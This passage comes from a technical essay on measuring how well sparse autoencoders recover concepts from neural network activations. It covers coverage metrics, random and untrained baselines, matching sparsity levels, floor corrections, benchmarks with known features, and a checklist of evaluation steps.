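It also fits the value at which coverage levels off. A random dictionary with two atoms per dimension scored 0.914 in this setting. In the large-dimension approximation, a penalty that gives about 0.90 at two atoms per dimension gives 0.97 at four. So a random dictionary as large as the ones in the L0 sweep should score about 0.97, and the densest trained SAE scores nearly as high.

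Karvonen and colleagues found that best-match coverage in the board games was highest at moderate values of L0, where adding more active latents no longer improved reconstruction much. I would expect a measure of concept recovery to peak like this, but cone coverage on ViT-B/16 keeps rising to the end of the sweep.

Repeating the sweep with randomly rotated concept directions would help to show whether the wider cone is enough to explain the result. It would be enough if coverage of the rotated directions rose as steeply as coverage of the real ones. Rocchi and colleagues don't report such a test.

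### Ranking types of autoencoder

The same problem affects their comparison of SAE types. The table shows coverage on CUB and adds the untrained TopK dictionary from the sanity check. The vanilla SAE penalises the size of its latents, and the archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations.

| Dictionary | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.577 | 0.752 |
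| Vanilla | 0.729 | 0.576 | 0.750 |
| Random TopK | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.737 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.631 |
| BatchTopK | 0.641 | 0.279 | 0.377 |
| Archetypal | 0.541 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| TopK | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.141 |

Rocchi and colleagues suggest that the vanilla and JumpReLU SAEs discover a broader range of concepts. But they matched sparsity only "when feasible", and they don't give the L0 of each SAE. Changing L0 alone moved a TopK SAE from 0.147 to 0.837 on CUB with ResNet-50, a wider range than the whole ResNet-50 column. (The SAEs in that sweep had twice as many atoms, so the comparison is rough.)

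The two leaders, the vanilla and JumpReLU SAEs, look like denser versions of TopK, although only their actual L0 could confirm it. In the L0 sweep for this setting, top-k F1 fell from 0.099 to about 0.073 as the code became denser. In the ranking, both leaders have a top-k F1 of 0.073, while TopK has 0.093. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is harder to attribute to a difference in sparsity, because both let the researcher set L0 directly.

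The random dictionary has higher coverage than every trained type on ViT-B/16 and ranks third on the other two networks. Matching pursuit is level with it on ResNet-50, but has a lower R² (0.686 against 0.850) and a lower top-k F1 (0.054 against 0.060). Ranking by coverage would put matching pursuit ahead of BatchTopK, which has a higher R² and top-k F1.

The order of the types stays much the same when Rocchi and colleagues replace the CBM with one trained in a different way, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular CBM. L0 could still be the cause of the ranking, because any differences in L0 between the SAEs remain when the CBM changes.

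### Limiting the atoms for each concept

Without a sparsity penalty, random atoms (for example, 4,096 atoms in 2,048 dimensions) get high cone coverage by combining very many atoms to represent each concept. Limiting each concept to $s$ atoms therefore lowers their score drastically.

The cosine between a random atom and a fixed direction is roughly $z/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The best one-atom approximation uses the atom with the largest $z$, which is about 3.6 for 4,096 draws. With $d = 2048$, that atom reconstructs $3.6^2/2048$, or about 0.6%, of the squared length.

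For several atoms, let $z_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th largest draw. Random atoms are nearly at right angles to each other, so their contributions almost add up:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_s \approx \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{s} z_{(i)}^2 .$$

The chosen atoms overlap slightly because they all lean towards the same concept, and the denominator corrects for this. For the twenty best atoms, the average of $z^2$ is about 8.5, so $S$ is $20 \times 8.5/2048 = 0.083$ and coverage is about 0.08.

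| Atoms allowed per concept | 4,096 random atoms, 2,048 dimensions | 1,536 random atoms, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 100 | about 0.24 | about 0.4 |
| No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An exhaustive search might find a better set than the twenty atoms with the highest cosines. For the larger dictionary, the best set could rebuild at most about 13%, based on the number of possible sets of twenty and the chance that each one rebuilds a given share.

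The limit works because each random atom contributes little. A single trained atom with a cosine of 0.3 to the concept reconstructs 9% of the concept's squared length, slightly more than the twenty best random atoms do together. Doubling the larger random dictionary to 8,192 atoms doesn't help much either, raising its score with twenty atoms from about 0.08 to 0.09.

Limiting the number of atoms also makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. One can choose the atoms one at a time and then fit non-negative weights to them by least squares. Doubling the length of a concept direction then just doubles the fitted weights, so the direction's own coverage no longer depends on how large the CBM's weights grew.

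The right limit is a matter of judgement. A trained SAE may split "curved beak" into separate atoms for thirty species, and coverage with a limit of five would then miss a concept that the dictionary contains. The floor also depends on the number of dimensions, as the two columns show. It is therefore best to compute coverage at several limits and compare each score with that of a random dictionary of the same size under the same limit. Rocchi and colleagues define the number of atoms in a recipe as a measure of its complexity, but they don't report it, so we can't tell from their scores how many atoms the trained dictionaries needed.

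### Moving every method to one L0

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, show how to match L0 across very different SAEs. They compared eight types on OthelloGPT, the network from the board-game experiments, to see which type's latents best reveal an illegal move. Each SAE had 8,192 latents and 512 input dimensions. At default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so any difference between two types could have come from their different densities.

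They matched the SAEs in three steps:

1. For each type, they found the settings with the best average of four rescaled measures: coverage, board reconstruction, explained variance, and how well the network still predicts moves from the SAE's reconstruction.
2. They averaged the L0 of the eight winners, which gave a target of 219.16.
3. For each type, they took the SAE whose L0 was closest to the target on a logarithmic scale, whatever its score.

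The chosen SAEs have an L0 between 184 and 260, so the densest is 1.4 times as dense as the sparsest, compared with 56 times at the defaults. In the last step, choosing the best score near the target instead of choosing by L0 would have favoured types with more SAEs to choose from.

Matching L0 did not remove other differences between the SAEs. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, and five of the SAEs were trained on raw activations and three on rescaled ones. Cao and colleagues included no random dictionary, so the comparison can rank the eight types but can't show how much of each type's score comes from training.

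They also point out a quirk in the code that Karvonen and colleagues wrote for scoring Othello. It divides by 192 properties, 64 of which describe empty squares and never count, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. Cao and colleagues left this uncorrected to keep their figures comparable with the earlier ones, which implies that the published SAE scores have the same ceiling. (The linear probe's 0.99 must come from a different calculation.)

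If so, the random network's 0.27 becomes 0.41 and the trained network's 0.52 becomes 0.78. This would change the earlier interpretation of both scores. The corrected 0.41 is almost exactly what always-on latents would get, so density could explain all of it. The corrected 0.78 is well above that, and also above the 0.67 that latents could get by detecting only whether a square is full.

### When one L0 doesn't suit every method

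Comparing methods at the same L0 is fair only if that L0 suits them all about equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that SAEs learn the wrong atoms when it is set too low or too high.

They tested this on artificial activations. In the smallest test, five orthogonal features were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, the atoms for the other four each picked up a component of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component.

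Mixing features in one atom improves reconstruction when too few latents can be active at once. If two features usually occur together, an atom that contains some of both captures more of the activation than an atom for either alone. In a test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

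Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many atoms correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 did not fully recover.

The two explanations for rising cone coverage could both be true. In the artificial data, atoms were closest to orthogonal at the true L0, because they shared the fewest mixed-in components. So if the sparsest SAEs of Rocchi and colleagues were below the correct L0, raising it could have both improved the atoms and spread them out. But cone coverage doesn't show when L0 is too high, since on ViT-B/16 it was still rising at 307 active latents.

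In real language models the correct L0 is unknown. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probes using a few latents did best at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0, perhaps because it can set a separate threshold for each latent. A comparison at an L0 of 750 would therefore favour JumpReLU, while both types would perform poorly at an L0 of 50.

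The best L0 can also depend on the test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) pairs each of its SAEs with the published JumpReLU SAE that has the closest L0. Among its own SAEs with about 16,000 latents, an L0 of 320 was always best on one set of probing tasks, but not always on SAEBench.

The correct L0 may also differ between trained and untrained networks, since an untrained network's activations contain little beyond the input. Giving both SAEs the same L0 could therefore disadvantage the untrained baseline.

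The remedy is to train the method and its baseline at the same series of L0 values, with the same number of atoms, and plot both scores against L0. If the method scores higher at every L0, the choice of L0 can't explain its lead. If the curves cross, its lead holds only for part of the range. One can also compare the best point on each curve, provided both curves have the same number of points and the final scores come from fresh data.

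Korznikov and colleagues used five L0 values from 80 to 320 for each SAE and its frozen baselines, but repeated training with different seeds only at an L0 of 160. *Beyond SAEs* also varies dictionary size, with three expansion factors at each of three L0 levels.

For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the random dictionary's curve would be a flat line at about 0.97. The trained SAE stays below that line at every L0, so ordinary cone coverage would not show a benefit from training at any L0. With at most twenty atoms per concept, the random dictionary would score about 0.18, which a trained dictionary could beat if each concept had even one atom with a cosine of 0.45 to that concept.

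## From a raw coverage score to evidence

A raw coverage score combines real matches with luck, latent density and information already present in the input. Researchers can measure most of these contributions, and the procedure is similar across networks. Most of the steps below are for best-match coverage, and notes explain where cone coverage needs something different.

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

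Best-match coverage selects a latent and a threshold for each concept on the same inputs used to score them, so chance matches inflate the score. Splitting the data prevents this. On one half, the researcher computes each latent's maximum value and chooses the latent and threshold with the best F1 for each concept. The researcher then keeps the maximum values, latents and thresholds fixed and counts only the F1 on the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data.

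The split has to keep related inputs together. A knight that reaches f3 on move 2 may stay there for twenty moves. If positions from that game fall into both halves, a latent that happens to fire throughout the game will match the knight's position in both, and the same coincidence will be counted twice. A researcher who trains many SAEs and reports the best one needs a third set of games for the final score.

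Fresh data doesn't lower the score of an always-on latent, which does equally well on both halves. That requires a floor.

### The floor and its spread

The baseline is an untrained network or a random dictionary, depending on the claim. It has to go through the same selection and scoring as the method, with the same number of latents and the same L0.

The baseline should be run several times, with new random weights each time, because its score varies too. Rocchi and colleagues report a coverage of 0.7498 for the untrained dictionary with ViT-B/16 on CUB, and a standard deviation of 0.0000 over three seeds. In their other five settings the standard deviation is between 0.007 and 0.036, so the 0.0000 suggests that those three runs weren't independent.

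Chanin derives how large a difference between two scores has to be before it is reliable at the 95% level. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, estimated from five runs, and each method has a single score, the difference must exceed about $3.93\,s$. If each method has $S$ runs, the threshold for the difference between their averages is

$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

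where $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This works out at $2.3\,s$ for three runs each and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin gives 1.6 and 1.0, which are too low for the formula.)

The TopK SAE's coverage on CUB with ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.045 over three seeds. With that spread and three runs each, two SAEs would need to differ by about 0.10 for the difference to be distinguishable from seed variation. The JumpReLU and vanilla SAEs in the same comparison differed by 0.003.

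### Correcting for the floor

A gain of 0.1 means more when only 0.2 was left to gain. The usual correction therefore divides the gain by the room above the floor:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} .$$

This correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters. With an untrained network as the floor, chess gets $(0.48 - 0.11)/(1 - 0.11) = 0.42$ and Othello gets $(0.52-0.27)/(1-0.27) = 0.34$, so chess ranks higher even though Othello has the higher raw score.

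Using 1 in the denominator assumes that a perfect score is possible. An alternative is to use the score of a linear probe, which estimates what a linear method could achieve.

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Coverage, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, ceiling of 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Corrected, linear probe as ceiling | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Corrected, highest possible score as ceiling | 0.44 | 0.63 |

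The probes score 0.98 and 0.99, so they hardly change anything. Cao and colleagues pointed out that some properties never count in the Othello scoring code. The last row assumes that this limited the published SAE scores to 0.667. Under that assumption, Othello is again well ahead of chess. Chess has a milder version of the problem because pawns never stand on the first or last rank. As a result, 32 of its 768 properties are never true, which limits coverage to 0.96 if the average includes them.

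Which game ranks higher therefore depends on the ceiling. Uncertainty about the floor matters less here, because with a ceiling of 1, Othello's floor would have to fall from 0.27 to 0.18 for Othello to match chess.

The correction also assumes that a method either detects a concept perfectly or scores exactly the floor on it. If the method detects a share $x$ of the concepts, its score is then $x + (1-x)\cdot\text{floor}$, and solving for $x$ gives the formula. Real latents are often partly right, so a corrected score of 0.42 doesn't mean that the SAE found 42% of the concepts.

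A latent that is partly right can score zero after correction for a floor. Suppose a concept holds for half of the inputs, and a latent fires on half of those and nowhere else. The latent is never wrong when it fires, but its F1 is 0.67, the same as that of an always-on latent. If the always-on latent sets the floor, the corrected score is zero. Correlation distinguishes the two, at 0.58 for the precise latent and 0 for the always-on one.

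When raw coverage falls below the floor, the corrected score has no useful scale. With an untrained dictionary as the floor, the corrected score for cone coverage is −1.1 for ResNet-50 on CUB and −10.5 for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The second score is so extreme mainly because its floor is 0.914, which makes the divisor only 0.086.

### One concept at a time

The average can obscure which concepts account for the score. The next table gives a separate corrected score for each of seven of the chess properties, using the coverage and probe scores of Karvonen and colleagues.

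| Chess property | Coverage | Floor | Linear probe | Corrected, ceiling of 1 | Corrected, probe as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
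| Player to move can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| There is a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| There is a pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The raw score for having a queen is twice the score for being able to capture one, but the two are level after the correction. When the probe's score is used as the ceiling, being able to capture a queen scores clearly higher, because a probe can't detect it very well from the activations either. The probe isn't a strict upper limit, though, since the best latent for "can give check" scored higher than the probe on the untrained network. Choosing the probe's threshold to maximise F1, as coverage does for latents, would make the comparison fairer.

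Corrected scores are unreliable where the floor is high. Because the published scores are rounded to two decimals, the corrected score for having a queen could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.53. Correcting the average score reduces this problem, because the result is an average of the individual corrected scores weighted by one minus the floor, so concepts with high floors get little weight. For the first two properties in the table, correcting the average gives 0.96, while averaging the corrected scores gives 0.71. The corrected average is the better headline figure, and the individual scores belong in a table beside it.

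The coverage score also depends on which properties are on the list. The strategic list for chess has 12 single properties, such as forks and pins, and 128 that concern individual squares the opponent threatens or the player can move to, so an average over all 140 mostly reflects those 128.

Grouping concepts by base rate shows another pattern that an average can hide. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data in which feature frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, far more than the other designs, but every design recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Someone who sees only the 43% figure might expect any given rare feature to have a fair chance of being recovered.

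Reports of best-match coverage should also list, for each base-rate group, the score of an always-on latent ($2p/(1+p)$) and the number of positive examples in the scoring half. The count matters because an F1 based on six positives is weak evidence, however well the researcher split the data.

### Companion measures and their own floors

Rocchi and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough, and they prove that some of their measures can give conflicting results. One proof uses the earlier construction, in which two atoms on either side of a concept direction reconstruct it exactly. The construction works at any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees between atom and concept, but it needs a total weight of $1/\cos\theta$, which is 2 at 60 degrees and 57 at 89 degrees. An L1 penalty therefore excludes the extreme cases but not the moderate ones.

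Another proof concerns R², which measures how well all the latents together predict the concept scores. Take $m$ independent concepts $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each present half the time, and define the latents as

$$s_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} z_\ell + \epsilon z_j ,$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$. Each latent is nearly the same total count of concepts, plus a trace of its own. A linear regression can undo the mixing exactly, so R² is 1. But the correlation between a latent and its own concept is only

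$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1+\epsilon)^2 + m - 1}},$$

or about 0.10 for 100 concepts and a small $\epsilon$.

These latents are almost always on, unlike those in a sparse autoencoder, but a sparse example is easy to build. If a dictionary splits a rare concept evenly among 100 latents that never fire together, their sum predicts the concept perfectly, while each latent again has a correlation of about 0.10 with it. R² alone can't distinguish this split from a single latent that matches the concept. Whether the split counts as finding the concept depends on what the researcher wants to do with the latents.

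R² also has a high baseline on small datasets. On CUB with ResNet-50, the untrained dictionary reached 0.85, against 0.957 for the trained one. Rocchi and colleagues describe no held-out set for the regression. If they scored it on the same images they fitted it to, $p$ predictors of pure noise would give an R² of about $p/n$ on $n$ images. With 4,096 latents and 5,994 training images, that is 0.68.

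The perfect scores mentioned earlier fit this reading, because R² reaches 1.0000 only for SAEs with more latents than the 5,994 images, on ResNet-50 and DINOv2. The ViT-B/16 SAE has 6,144 latents, only 150 more than the number of images, and its R² is 0.977. A few hundred dead latents would be enough to prevent a perfect fit.

If this reading is right, correcting for the noise level of 0.68 reduces the untrained dictionary's R² from 0.85 to 0.53 and the trained SAE's from 0.957 to 0.86, which widens the gap between them. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, the noise level is negligible, and the untrained dictionaries score 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the trained ones.

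Coverage ignores latents that match no concept, so it also needs to be reported with measures that account for the latents. One is the share of latents that match any concept on held-out data. Another is the number of different latents among the best matches, since one diffuse latent can be the best match for many concepts. A strict version allows each latent to match only one concept and finds the pairing with the highest total score. All these measures need floors too, and a low share of matched latents may only mean that the concept list is short.

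### Whether the network uses the concept

A latent can track a concept that has no effect on what the network does. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent and observe the output. In a chess network, they could remove the "knight on f3" latent's contribution from the activation and check whether the network stops predicting moves by that knight while still predicting moves by other pieces. Removing a random vector of the same size would provide a baseline.

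An experiment by Chanin shows what such tests can detect. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its atoms, so that each latent kept its activity but received another latent's direction. Chanin also built a random SAE with the same L0. The table gives the average scores on six measures from SAEBench.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
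| The same on a larger set of tasks (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

SCR trains a probe on biased data, for example data where every doctor is a man, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

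Shuffling doesn't affect the first three measures or best-match coverage, because they depend only on when latents are active. Cone coverage wouldn't change either, since the dictionary still contains the same atoms. A dictionary in which almost every latent has the wrong direction could therefore keep its full score on both kinds of coverage. The three measures based on the effect of altering latents all drop sharply.

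The floors for the first three measures are also high. After correcting for the random SAE, the scores of 0.858, 0.881 and 0.790 become 0.45, 0.53 and 0.31.

On causal editing, the trained SAE scores 0.697 and the random SAE scores 0.29. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, which is a stricter baseline for the trained SAE than the random SAE's score. The random SAE scores below 0.5 because its edits do damage without achieving their purpose.

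Even a successful edit shows only that the direction can influence the output. The network might not rely on the direction under ordinary conditions, especially if the edit pushes the activation much further than real inputs do.

### Benchmarks with known features

On a real network, nobody can check whether a measure gives high scores to the right dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data that makes this check possible. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of about 34 active features from a set of 16,384. The most frequent features have a nominal firing rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is. Two children of the same parent are never active together.

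They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE can hold. To score an SAE, they match each latent to the true feature closest to its atom and compute the F1 between the two. Every latent is scored, so a junk latent lowers the average. This penalty is fair here because the list of true features is complete. A partial list would also penalize latents that match real concepts missing from it.

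The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision for every design.

Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but had poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by putting them into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the true features less well. Observing this directly requires data whose true features are known.

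A design that fails on data built so that every feature is a direction probably won't do better on a real network. Success on such data is weaker evidence that the design will work on a real network, because real concepts may not be single directions and nobody knows how many there are or how correlated they are.

### How reliable the usual measures are

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of the six SAEBench measures in the table above. Chanin tested whether each measure gives the same result when rerun, agrees with the truth on artificial data, and can distinguish SAEs at different stages of training or with different designs.

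For the first question, Chanin scored one published SAE five times with different random seeds. For the second, Chanin took 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data and computed the rank correlation between each measure and how closely the SAEs' atoms matched the true directions.

| Measure | Score | Smallest reliable difference between single runs | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
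| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Not tested separately |
| Probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |

TPP can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by more than the TPP score itself, and it has no correlation with the truth. SCR does better with ten latents, but its correlation with the truth falls to −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The causal editing score looks very stable partly because when one of its two halves rises, the other falls. Each half has a standard deviation of almost 0.02.

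With 500 latents, TPP and SCR scores also declined during training, as cone coverage did for Rocchi and colleagues. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics. This is another reason to disregard the untrained language model's higher TPP score in SAEBench.

The other measures have trouble detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and computed 34 scores for each SAE. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from noise. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were causal editing and two versions of sae-probes. The measures agreed moderately on the ranking of very different SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the similar variants.

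The audit doesn't include either kind of coverage. Best-match coverage would be easy to add on the artificial data, using the known features as the reference list. Until someone does this, there is no direct evidence that a small rise in coverage means a better dictionary.

### A checklist and an example

1. Choose latents and thresholds on one part of the data and score them on another, keeping related inputs together.
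2. Run an untrained network and a random dictionary through the same procedure, with the same number of latents, the same L0 and at least five seeds.
3. Shuffle the labels among inputs that share obvious surface features, and score again.
4. Report the raw score, the floor, its spread and the corrected score, and name the ceiling.
5. List the scores by concept, with base rates and numbers of positive examples.
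6. Add a measure that starts from the latents, with its own floor.
7. For cone coverage, limit the number of atoms per concept and compare with randomly rotated concept directions.
8. Change the latents and observe the output before claiming that the network uses a concept.

Suppose an SAE for a network trained on transcripts of draughts games has a reported coverage of 0.56 on 100 concepts. Twenty of the concepts, such as "the player to move has at least eight pieces", hold in about half of all positions. The other eighty, such as "a king stands on square 12", hold in about 2%.

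| | 20 common concepts | 80 rare concepts | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and scored on the same games | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Scored on new games | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Random dictionary on the trained network | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Labels shuffled among positions with the same move number | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

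Scoring on new games lowers the score for rare concepts by 0.06 and barely lowers it for common ones. With the untrained network as the floor and the probe as the ceiling, the corrected scores are 0.28 for common concepts, 0.44 for rare ones and 0.43 overall. Common concepts had the higher raw score, but their corrected score is lower.

They also fail the shuffling test. Their score is 0.77 with both the real and the shuffled labels, so the latents follow the progress of the game and provide no evidence about the pieces. The trained network beat the untrained one on these concepts only because it tracks the move number better.

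The rare concepts pass, with coverage 0.36 above the untrained network's and 0.14 above the random dictionary's. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.015, a difference of 0.022 would be reliable. The gap is smaller for the random dictionary, so much of the score was available from the trained network without any SAE training.

Suppose the researcher then removes the best latents for ten of the rare concepts, one at a time. The network's predicted moves change as they should in seven cases, compared with one case for random directions of the same size. The researcher can now make three claims that the raw coverage score of 0.56 did not support on its own: the network learned many of the rare properties, SAE training made them easier to find in single latents, and at least some of those latents affect the network's choice of moves.
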